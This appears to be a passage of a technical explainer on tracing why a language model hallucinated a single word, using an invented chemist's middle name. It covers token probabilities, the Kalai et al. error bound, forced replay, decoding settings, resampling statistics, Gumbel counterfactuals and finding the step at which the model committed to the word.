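# Finding out why a language model made up a particular word: token probabilities, attribution and probing

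## How a language model produces a word, and where a false one can come from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, a sampling program picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The answers are usually fluent and often right, but sometimes they contain a detail that is false or that nothing available to the model supports. Researchers call this hallucination, and much of their work on it measures how often models err and on what kinds of question. A developer or an auditor may instead want to know where one word in one answer came from. The explanation lies partly in the text and the probabilities and partly inside the network.

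In the example used throughout, a user asks a model for a short biography of the chemist Elena Marsh, and the answer opens with "Elena Rose Marsh". The request doesn't give her a middle name, so "Rose" is the hallucinated token, the unit of text that begins the false or unsupported content. The chemist and the model are invented, and all the numbers are illustrative.

### From text to a probability for the next word

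Language models work on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, word pieces and punctuation marks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model can receive as four tokens, D/EEP/SEE/K. An unusual middle name might take several tokens. For simplicity, this section treats "Elena", "Rose" and "Marsh" as one token each.

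A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a series of additions. The network looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, and every layer then adds to the stream twice, first through attention and then through a feed-forward block, or MLP. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head computes how much weight to give the current position and every earlier one, gathers information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. At the position of "Elena" in the answer, for example, a head can bring in information from "Marsh" and "chemist" in the user's request. The MLP works on one position at a time. A common interpretation treats it as a memory in which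 each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own vector. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into the next-token distribution:

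p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary,

where z(w) is the logit of token w. Suppose, for illustration, that only three tokens could follow "Elena", and that their logits are 5 for "Marsh", 4 for "Rose" and 3 for "Marie". The exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 20.1, so the probabilities come to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The layers only add to the stream and the unembedding is linear, so the logit of "Rose" is a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the starting vector. Researchers can use these terms to look for the parts of the network that raised the logit. But models rescale the stream before each block, so the sum is exact only if one treats that scale as fixed. A component can also affect the logit indirectly, by changing what later layers read.

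Decoding settings, such as temperature, determine how the sampling program picks one token from the distribution. The program appends that token to the text, and the next forward pass treats it like any other input. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. Once "Rose" is in the text, the model conditions every later token on it, so a second "Elena Rose Marsh" three sentences later may just be a copy of the first.

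The weights, the numbers that fill these matrices, come from training. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability p of each token that actually came next. This lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the text, and produces the base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through instruction tuning on example dialogues, preference training on answers that people or other models have rated, or reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. As OpenAI points out in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), nothing in pretraining labels a statement as true or false. The network gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate their distribution.

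### Why any middle name, and why this one

In the toy numbers, the model could have gone straight on to "Marsh". It put 0.335 of its probability on middle names of any kind, which is the insertion probability, and "Rose" took 73% of that share:

P("Rose") = P(any middle name) × P("Rose", given a middle name) = 0.335 × 0.73 ≈ 0.245

The two factors can have unrelated causes. The first depends on the form of the answer. Biographies in reference works often open with a full name, so a network trained on many of them will put some probability on a middle name at that point, whoever the subject is. The second depends on which names the network gives the most probability when it is writing a middle name. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an opinion essay, has a close parallel. In "I went out with my friend Mr. ___", any reader can tell that a surname comes next, and without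 more information the best guess is a common one such as Smith.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) show that networks learned general knowledge before knowledge about individuals. They trained small networks, by default with eight layers and 44 million parameters, on synthetic biographies of people with unique names and six attributes, such as birthplace and university. The networks first learned how common each attribute value was overall. By the end of that phase, they predicted about as well as possible without any information on individuals. Performance then stalled, for longer when the data contained more people, before the networks learned which value belonged to whom.

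If this carries over to large models, "Rose" for an obscure chemist seems to come from general name frequencies. But as soon as the networks began to store facts about individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data. Even if a model gave "Rose" a much higher probability than any other name, that would therefore be poor evidence that it had stored anything about Elena Marsh.

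### Candidate sources

Five things could have put "Rose" on the page. Each goes with a comparison that would help to test it.

| Candidate source | What it would mean for "Rose" | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw | "Rose" had a modest probability and the sampling happened to land on it | Other draws from the same distribution |
| A preference from post-training | Later training made full names, or this name, more likely | The base model on the same text |
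| The prompt or retrieved text | A request for her "full name", or some other Rose on a retrieved page, raised the probability | The same model with that wording changed |
| An association in the weights | Pretraining tied "Rose" to "Elena", to "Marsh" or to middle names in general | Other subjects' names, and the training data itself |
| A failure to hold back | Whatever normally makes the model omit an unknown detail, or decline to give it, did not act | Questions on which the same model does hold back |

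Earlier studies proposed most of these causes. Kalai and colleagues' list of previously proposed causes includes decoding randomness, misleading alignment training, rare facts in the training data and hijacked context. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* divides hallucinations more coarsely, into those induced by a poor prompt and those internal to the model. That is enough for choosing between rewriting a prompt and changing a model, but not for explaining a single word, because "internal" covers four of the five rows above, and those four call for different tests.

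The last row is the least obvious, since a missing fact might seem to explain a false one without further help. Evidence against that comes from *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, in which researchers gave 57 models 200 fabricated species names each and explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply. About a third of the 11,399 answers assigned a property to a species that does not exist. The rate for individual models ran from 0.5% to 92%. No model could have had the facts, so ignorance cannot account for the spread. What differed was whether ignorance led to "NA" or to an invented answer. (Some work has located internal features that hold an answer back, which belongs with the tracing of features.)

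These possible causes act at different levels, and several can be true at once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*. They put 4,326 short factual questions to two OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% unanswered and got 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini left 2.6% unanswered and got 76.8% wrong. When the researchers added a line to each question stating the scoring rule, which gave no points for abstaining, GPT-5-mini's non-answers fell to 1.5% and its errors rose to 76.7%.

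The cause of one of those additional errors depends on what the model is compared with. The cause is the added line if the comparison is with the same model under the plain prompt, and the gap in the weights if it is with a model that had the fact in its weights. Both explanations are correct. The word "Rose" may likewise have several causes. Sampling may have picked it at a chance of one in four, post-training may have raised that chance from one in fifty, and pretraining may have made "Rose" the most likely middle name in the first place (these figures are also illustrative).

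So a diagnosis has to include a comparison with another draw, another checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some stage of training) or another prompt. "Post-training caused it" means that the base model would have been much less likely to write the word after the same text. This doesn't explain why the word was "Rose" and not "Marie".

### Why a base model must get some details wrong

Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, then all at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argue that a network trained only on true text would still produce false details. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

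The task of pretraining is to match the distribution of real text. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that does this well, from a finite amount of text, must put some probability on falsehoods. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats its (true) training text, but both fail to match the distribution.

They get there through a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Let V be the set of valid plausible texts and E the set of false ones. Build a test from equal parts real text and false texts picked at random, and use the language model as the classifier: accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts, and reject it otherwise. Then

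error rate of the model ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing probabilities for the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts a false text, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the classifier rejects valid texts, those texts have some total probability in real writing, and a calibrated model gives about the same total to all texts below the threshold, valid or false. The valid ones can receive only a little of that total, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest goes to false ones.

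The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold up or down together would be an easy way to lower the cross-entropy loss. The term |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

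The misclassification rate depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help it predict a new one. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear many times in the training data.

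The share of facts seen only once helps estimate the error rate because it approximates the probability that the next fact will be new, by an estimator of Alan Turing's, and the errors occur on new facts. The full bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. That correction is about 12 percentage points at a million examples and 1.5 at a hundred million, so the bound is informative only for large training sets.

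The result has several stated limits. It covers only base models. A program that used a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, and post-training can move a model away from calibration. The analysis of arbitrary facts also makes the simplifying assumption that every possible answer is equally likely beforehand. The count of facts that appear only once does not explain every error. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though these get many mentions, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store such facts poorly.

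Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop calibration from the argument. They conclude that any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate. This is compatible with the program that answers "I don't know", since that program makes no new statements. The result depends on the strong assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which rules out sound generalisation. Their setting also has no prompts.

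Elena Marsh's middle name is like a birthday in that nothing about being a chemist predicts it. The comparison is loose, because some middle names are far more common than others and a biography can leave the middle name out. For open-ended requests such as biographies, Kalai and colleagues count a whole response as an error if it contains any falsehood, so their bound applies to how often responses contain a falsehood. The bound is a reason to expect some invented details from a base model, but it can't be used to tell whether "Rose" came from the weights, the prompt or the draw.

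Telling these causes apart requires examining the particular answer, starting with the easiest tests. An investigator feeds the finished text back through the model to recover its probabilities, finds the position where the model produced the false name instead of an alternative, and repeats the measurement on the base model. Examining the network's internals is worthwhile only after these tests. This involves reading the model's prediction layer by layer, intervening on parts of the prompt and the computation, and tracing the features involved. Trained detectors and a search of the training data add other kinds of evidence. The resulting diagnosis must still hold up under tests designed to disprove it.

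## Replaying the output and separating chance from preference

"Rose" may have been a fluke of sampling, or the model may have made it so probable that almost any draw would have produced it. An investigator can usually tell which by recovering the probability of "Rose" at that point in the answer, without looking inside the network. If it was a fluke, changing the decoding settings may be enough to fix it, but a strong preference for the name means that the cause lies in the prompt, the training or the weights.

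### What to record

The model receives more text than the user typed. Chat applications usually put a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, before the user's message, and a chat template adds markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Earlier turns and retrieved documents are also part of the prompt. All of this text affects the probabilities, so a replay without the system prompt can give a quite different probability for "Rose".

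The record also needs the exact model version, the decoding settings, the random seed if there was one, and the token ids (the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary). The ids are necessary because different tokens can look the same in print. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts a headline about a smartphone into a news category. Its two most likely tokens both print as "Technology", one with a probability of about 100% and the other close to zero. They probably differ in a leading space. A name can also be split into tokens in more than one way, and running the finished text through the tokeniser again doesn't always reproduce the model's split.

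An investigator who controls the machine should also record its hardware and software versions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists the GPU model, the driver version and library updates among the things that can change a model's arithmetic.

### Forced replay

Forced replay feeds the finished text back to the model and reads off the probabilities. No sampling takes place, so the seed plays no part. The steps are:

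1. Join the token ids of the whole prompt and the whole answer into one sequence.
2. Run one forward pass over it. Each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so a single pass gives the next-token distribution at every point in the answer, each based on the same text the model had when it wrote the next word.
3. For the probability of "Rose", read the distribution at the token before it, "Elena". The output at each position is a prediction of the following token, and reading one position too late is an easy mistake.
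4. List the alternatives at that position, and add up the probabilities of all those that would start a middle name. The sum is the insertion probability.

Most software reports log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these probabilities. They are convenient for names that take several tokens because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If "Rosalind" took two tokens with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, the log-probabilities −2.30 and −0.11 would add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09.

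vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, supports replay through what it calls prompt log-probabilities. The investigator submits the finished text as if it were a prompt and asks for the log-probability of each token in it. vLLM can normally reuse stored work on a text it has already processed, but it doesn't store log-probabilities, so it recomputes the full prompt for such a request.

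### Why the replayed numbers can differ

Even with a perfect record, the replay may not reproduce the original probabilities exactly. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example, in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A forward pass contains a huge number of additions, and the software orders them partly according to the batch size, which is the number of requests it is processing together. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at the time.

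To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which should always pick the most probable token. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but rounding could also determine whether a model picks a true or a false detail. When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

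Number format also affects whether a replay gives the same output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under greedy decoding, always taking the top token, on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, more than 90% of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between setups, compared with only 2.2% in a 32-bit format. At one point of divergence, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one setup, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

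The effect of this variation on the probability of "Rose" depends on how close that probability is to 0 or 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same prompts 50 times in changing batches and tracked the ten most likely tokens at each position. For about 90% of these tokens the probability moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and for roughly 1% it moved by as much as five points. The large movements were at probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The raw logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax reduces the effect near 0 and 1. A small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If the logit moves by 0.05, a probability of 0.50 shifts by more than a percentage point and one of 0.99 by only 0.05 points. So a single replay is enough to identify the fragile positions, where several candidates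 have sizeable probabilities.

There is no reliable way to correct a replay for batch size. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew as batches went from 2 to 16 requests on a single GPU, but Yuan and colleagues, using two or four GPUs, found more variation at a batch size of 8 than at 32. Both groups attribute the rounding differences to the order in which the GPU's parallel threads run. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. If the lab is right, a replay run alone on a fixed machine will give the same result every time, but that result can still differ from the original, which ran in an unknown batch.

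Replay also does the arithmetic differently from generation, because it processes the whole text at once instead of one token at a time. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a thread on vLLM's user forum, a user suspected this was why a replay in another program gave values that differed by less than 1%. Quantisation is a bigger change. It stores the weights in fewer bits, often eight or four, to save memory, so replaying the text on a quantised copy means using a slightly different model.

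Some software has a mode that can prevent the batch effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one for SGLang, another open-source program for running models. In 50 trials under changing batches, one test prompt gave 18 different outputs in normal mode but only one in deterministic mode. Generation was about 34% slower on average in deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch invariance* documents a similar mode, which may also reduce speed. Neither mode helps with an answer generated before it was switched on.

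Small mismatches rarely matter for a diagnosis. If the log gives "Rose" a probability of 0.15 and the replay gives 0.14, rounding is enough to explain the difference. If the replay gives 0.01, the cause is more likely a wrong chat template, a different model version or a missing piece of the prompt.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The probability from the replay is usually not the probability with which the sampling program picked the word, because the decoding settings come in between. Temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax:

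p_T(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens, and one above 1 makes the distribution more even. The tokens' ranking by probability stays the same.

Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest. Top-p ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list, counting from the top, whose total reaches at least p. Both then rescale what is left. If S is the set of tokens kept, then

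p_S(w) = p(w) / Σ p(v), with the sum over the tokens v in S,

and every token outside S gets zero.

Suppose that replay gives a fuller distribution after "Elena" than in the earlier three-token example: "Marsh" 0.50, "Rose" 0.15, "Jane" 0.10, "Marie" 0.10, the initial "M." 0.05, and ten other middle names at 0.01 each. If the initial counts as a middle name, the insertion probability is 0.50.

At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling. The squares are 0.25 for "Marsh", 0.0225 for "Rose", 0.01 each for "Jane" and "Marie", 0.0025 for "M." and 0.001 for the other ten together, for a total of 0.296. "Rose" then has a probability of 0.0225/0.296, or 7.6%, and all middle names together have about 16%. Top-p at 0.8, applied to the original probabilities, keeps "Marsh", "Rose", "Jane" and "Marie", since the first three only reach 0.75. These four tokens total 0.85, of which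 the three middle names make up 0.35, so the insertion probability is 0.35/0.85, or 41%.

| Decoding settings (illustrative case) | "Marsh" | Any middle name | "Rose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 7.6% |
| Temperature 2 | 24% | 76% | 13% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 77% | 23% | 23% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 59% | 41% | 18% |
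| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Truncation makes a middle name less likely overall but makes "Rose" more likely, because "Rose" stays in the candidate set and gains part of the probability of the names that are removed. A developer who lowers top-p after seeing the error would get fewer invented middle names but would see "Rose" more often. The result in the last row depends on whether the program applies temperature or top-p first. If it applies temperature first, "Marsh" alone exceeds 0.8 and no other candidate remains. If it applies top-p first, the four names remain and the insertion probability is still about 15%.

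Other settings can also affect the choice, such as the repetition penalty that many programs offer. It lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, and some programs count tokens in the prompt as well as the answer. "Marsh" appears in the user's request. If the penalty lowered its logit by 1, its weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.18 before rescaling, and the probability of inserting the middle name would rise from 50% to 73%.

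### What the reported log-probabilities cover

The software may report log-probabilities from before or after these adjustments, and the two can differ substantially. In the example, the log-probability of "Rose" is −1.90 before a temperature of 0.5 is applied and −2.58 after. An investigator who mistakes the first value for the second will think the word was about twice as likely as it was.

By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities computed before temperature, penalties and truncation are applied. The `logprobs-mode` setting selects raw or processed values, as either log-probabilities or logits. The processed values include all adjustments, including temperature, top-k and top-p, so they are better for explaining why a particular token was drawn. The raw values are better for studying the model, but in the repetition-penalty case above they would not reflect the penalty.

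If a provider's documentation is unclear about whether log-probabilities are calculated before or after temperature is applied, sending the same prompt at two temperatures can settle the question. If the log-probability reported for the same token after the same text barely changes, the provider calculates it before applying temperature. Testing only at temperature 1 can't reveal the difference, because dividing the logits by 1 leaves them unchanged.

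Commercial services return much less probability data than a locally run model does. OpenAI's 2023 guide, since archived, describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token, along with up to five of the most likely alternatives. Sneiderman (2026) reports in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* that the maximum was 20 by April 2026, out of a vocabulary of more than 200,000 tokens. He also obtained log-probabilities from models served by Together AI and Groq. Access can differ between models from the same provider, so the documentation for the exact model is the one to check. vLLM also has a default maximum of 20, according to an automated answer in the forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, but whoever runs the program can raise it. Sneiderman did so and got about 99,000 values per position.

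Sneiderman checked what a shorter list of token probabilities leaves out. In open-ended text, the top 20 tokens missed more than 1% of the probability at about one position in five. With multiple-choice questions, cutting the list to five tokens did not change his measure of calibration. He also warns that some services return raw logits instead of log-probabilities, and the two can look similar.

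The missing part matters for a middle name, since the probability may be spread over hundreds of names. In the example, a list of five would show "Marsh", "Rose", "Jane", "Marie" and "M.", which add up to 0.90. The middle names in the list add up to 0.40, and the missing 0.10 might be other names or something else, so the investigator can only say that the insertion probability is between 0.40 and 0.50.

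The setting in OpenAI's guide also covers only the tokens the model generates. Without an equivalent of vLLM's prompt log-probabilities, a user can't submit an old answer for scoring and has to save the values when the model writes the answer.

Reasoning models are harder to replay because they write a long passage of working before the answer, and every token of the answer depends on it. According to *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, a blog post from around the turn of 2025, OpenAI showed users of its o1 model only a summary of this working. OpenAI's log-probability setting covers the tokens in the returned message but not the hidden reasoning. Without those hidden tokens, nobody outside the company can replay the answer exactly. If "Rose" first appeared in the hidden reasoning, its high probability in the visible answer would only show that the model copied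 it.

### Resampling from the same prefix

When a service returns no probabilities, an investigator can estimate them by repeated sampling. The investigator holds the text fixed up to and including "Elena", has the model continue it many times with different seeds, and counts how often it writes "Rose" and how often it writes any middle name. If the service won't continue a partly written answer, the investigator has to resample whole answers from the prompt. That measures something slightly different, because the wording before the name also varies.

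The mountain example in *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* shows that reported token probabilities can closely match the results of repeated sampling. Some websites list the height of Mount Bartle Frere in Australia as 1,622 metres, although a 2016 survey found 1,611. When the blogger asked GPT-4o for the height, the service reported a probability of 99.3% for "611" after "1," and 0.7% for "622". Out of 500 answers at temperature 1, 494 gave 1,611 and six gave 1,622.

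Six in 500 is 1.2%, not 0.7%, which is why the rate needs a confidence interval. If k of n draws contain the word and r = k/n, the Wilson interval at the 95% level is

(r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This interval works well even for rates near 0 or 1. For six in 500, it runs from 0.6% to 2.6%, so the reported 0.7% is compatible with the count. For "Rose", three hits in 20 draws would give an interval from 5% to 36%, which is too wide to be much use. Thirty hits in 200 would narrow it to 11% to 21%. If the word never appears in n draws, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1.5% for 200 draws.

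A rate near zero suggests that the original "Rose" was an unlucky draw, provided the settings really match. But the rate at which any middle name appears needs checking separately. If "Rose" turns up in 1% of draws and some middle name in half of them, chance explains why the name was "Rose" but not why there was a middle name at all, and the next run may produce "Elena Jane Marsh". A low-probability error is also unsurprising in an answer that someone picked out because it contained an error. If each of 100 positions has an independent 1% chance of a slip, 63% of answers will contain at least one.

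When a word's probability is in the middle range, both chance and the model's preference are needed to explain it. In the worked example, the random draw picked "Rose" from several continuations that the model had made likely. The draw explains why this answer has "Rose" and the next might not, but the investigator still has to find out why middle names got half the probability and why "Rose" was the most likely of them.

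If nearly every draw contains the word, random sampling explains very little, and the cause must be something all the draws share, such as the prompt, the weights or the text already written. Resampling or taking a majority vote over several answers won't remove the error. Most confident errors recur in this way, as the comparison of models before and after post-training will show.

The choice of decoding settings depends on the aim. Draws under the original settings show how often the deployed system would repeat the error. Draws at temperature 1, with no truncation or penalties, estimate the model's own distribution. If "Rose" is common under the original settings and rare in the temperature-1 draws, the settings are a large part of the cause. They would be a smaller part in the repetition-penalty case, where "Rose" would appear in about 22% of draws under the original settings and 15%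 of the temperature-1 draws.

### Would the same luck have produced this word?

Resampling shows how often the model produces "Rose" over many draws. An investigator may also ask whether the original draw would still have produced "Rose" if the prompt or the model had been different but the randomness had been the same. Answering this requires a description of sampling that separates the randomness from the model.

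The Gumbel-max trick provides one. For each token, the program draws a random number g(w) from a fixed bell-like distribution with a long right tail, called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest value of

z(w)/T + g(w).

This method selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness comes from the numbers g(w), which don't depend on the model, the prompt or the temperature, so the investigator can keep the same numbers while changing any of those.

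Suppose that in the worked example, at temperature 1, the noise was 0.20 for "Marsh" and 1.90 for "Rose". We can use log-probabilities in place of logits because this changes every score by the same amount and so doesn't affect which name wins. "Marsh" scores −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 and "Rose" scores −1.90 + 1.90 = 0, so "Rose" wins if all the other names score less. At temperature 0.5 the log-probabilities double, so the same noise would have given "Marsh" −1.19 and "Rose" −1.89, and the output would have been "Elena Marsh".

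*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this to generated text, holding the noise fixed while something else changes. Logs usually don't include the noise, but the observed text narrows it down, since "Rose" must have scored higher than every other token once the noise was added. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) provides an algorithm that draws noise values consistent with the text. A researcher can then reuse those values with an altered model to see how the same sentence would have come out.

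For a single token, the result even has a simple formula. Let p be the original distribution and q the changed one. The share of all "Rose"-producing draws that would produce "Rose" again is

1 / (p(Rose) × Σ max(p(v)/p(Rose), q(v)/q(Rose))), with the sum over all tokens v.

The formula takes the maximum because "Rose" has to beat each rival under both distributions, so only the harder comparison matters. Suppose, again for illustration, that the base model gives "Marsh" 0.70 and "Rose" 0.10, with the other names sharing 0.20 in the same proportions as before. In a fresh draw, the base model would write "Rose" 10% of the time. If we reuse the randomness that originally produced "Rose", the formula puts that chance at about 65%.

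The gap between 10% and 65% shows a limitation of the method. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* treats this stability as an advantage because it keeps the new text close to the old. For example, a token that won with odds of 0.6 to 0.4 is certain to win again if the change improves its odds to 0.7 to 0.3. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) objects that the method always raises the probability of the observed token. An investigator who ran only the fixed-noise test could conclude that the base model shares the preference for "Rose" when it mostly doesn't.

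The answer also depends on how the program turns randomness into a choice. Many samplers divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and pick the token whose segment contains a single random number. In the original model, "Marsh" might cover 0 to 0.50 and "Rose" 0.50 to 0.65. In the base model, "Marsh" covers 0 to 0.70, so every number that used to give "Rose" now gives "Marsh". The two distributions are the same as before, but the share drops from 65% to zero. Unless the original program used Gumbel noise, "the same luck" is therefore a convention the investigator chose rather than a fact about the run.

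SGLang's deterministic mode, for example, adds Gumbel noise to the logits and generates the noise from a seed that the user can set for each request. The most practical use is probably a paired comparison, in which an investigator runs the original prompt and an edited one with the same 200 seeds and counts the seeds for which "Rose" appears under only one of the prompts. Because both prompts get the same noise, the investigator needs fewer draws to detect a difference. The noise must line up for this to work. If the comparison involves two models, they must share a vocabulary, and an edit that lengthens the prompt must not shift the noise to different positions in the answer. Shared noise is much less useful after the first token at which the two answers differ, because each later token then follows a different text.

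### Why temperature 0 does not remove hallucination

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs treat the setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, whether or not it is true. In the worked example this removes the middle name, because "Marsh" is the most probable token. Lowering the temperature makes a false word rarer only if another token is more probable; otherwise the false word becomes more frequent. If the user had asked for her full name and the probabilities had been 0.40 for "Rose" and 0.30 for "Marsh" (illustrative again), sampling at temperature 1 would have printed "Rose" in 40% of answers, and greedy decoding would have printed it every time.

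The blogger asked GPT-4o for the height of Mount Bartle Frere. Putting the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account." before the question raised the probability of "622", part of the outdated height, from 0.7% to 67.9%. With that prompt, greedy decoding gives the outdated height every time, while ordinary sampling would give the newer one in about a third of answers.

A high probability does not guarantee a correct answer either. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Sneiderman found that Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave its answers an average probability of 91% and got 39% of them right. If the weights hold no information about Elena Marsh's middle name, changing the temperature cannot supply it. At best, greedy decoding will leave the name out, and otherwise it will print the most likely guess.

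Greedy decoding also continues from whatever the model has already written. After "Her full name was Elena", a middle name may be by far the most probable continuation, even if the model would not have added one after a plainer opening. In that case, a token several words before "Rose" made the error likely.

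## Finding the step at which the false word was chosen

Replay gives the probability of "Rose" at the position where it appears, but an opening such as "Her full name was" may already have made a middle name likely. After "Her", the sentence could still have been about her research. The commitment step is the position where the model chooses between the false content and its alternatives, and an investigator who examines only the visible error can miss it.

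In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a question whose answer was the actress Robin Tunney and had it reason step by step. The first step was to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972, and the model wrote "Mia Sara", who was born on 19 June 1967. When the researchers had the model continue from points before that name, its most common final answer was Robin Tunney. From "Mia" onwards, the most common answer switched abruptly to Mia Sara. The model's next step placed her in a film she had not appeared in. By the end of the text, the wrong answer had a probability of about 100%, but only because the model had already written that name.

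A reasoning model may settle on the false word in its reasoning, before it starts the answer. With open weights, the investigator can search the reasoning the same way as the answer. If the provider hides the reasoning, rerunning the whole request shows how often "Rose" appears but not where the model settled on it. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some intention before they speak, while a language model may settle what comes next only as it produces each word, though they mention hidden reasoning as a possible exception.

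### Cutting the answer and resampling

To locate the commitment step, an investigator can cut the answer at different positions and count how often the false content comes back. This is a simplified version of Bigelow and colleagues' method:

1. Use the replay to choose candidate positions, looking for high entropy and for alternatives with a real chance. Entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v), is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Bigelow and colleagues followed up to ten tokens at each position, each with a probability of at least 5%.
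2. Cut the answer just before a candidate position. Cut the list of token ids, not the printed text.
3. Have the model finish the answer many times, with the same prompt and decoding settings.
4. Count the finished answers that contain "Rose" and those that contain any middle name.
5. Repeat this at other positions. Where a rate jumps between two cuts, add more cuts until the jump falls on a single token.
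6. Replace that token with each likely alternative and resample. If the rates differ sharply between alternatives, the choice of this token made the difference.

Suppose that in another run the answer reads "Marsh was a chemist. Her full name was Elena Rose Marsh." The investigator draws 100 continuations from each cut, with these illustrative results:

| Part of the answer kept | Continuations with any middle name | Continuations with "Rose" |
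|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 14% |
| "Marsh was a chemist." | 14% | 4% |
| "Marsh was a chemist. Her" | 15% | 5% |
| "Marsh was a chemist. Her full" | 90% | 28% |
| "Marsh was a chemist. Her full name was Elena" | 92% | 30% |
| "Marsh was a chemist. Her full name was Elena Rose" | 100% | 100% |

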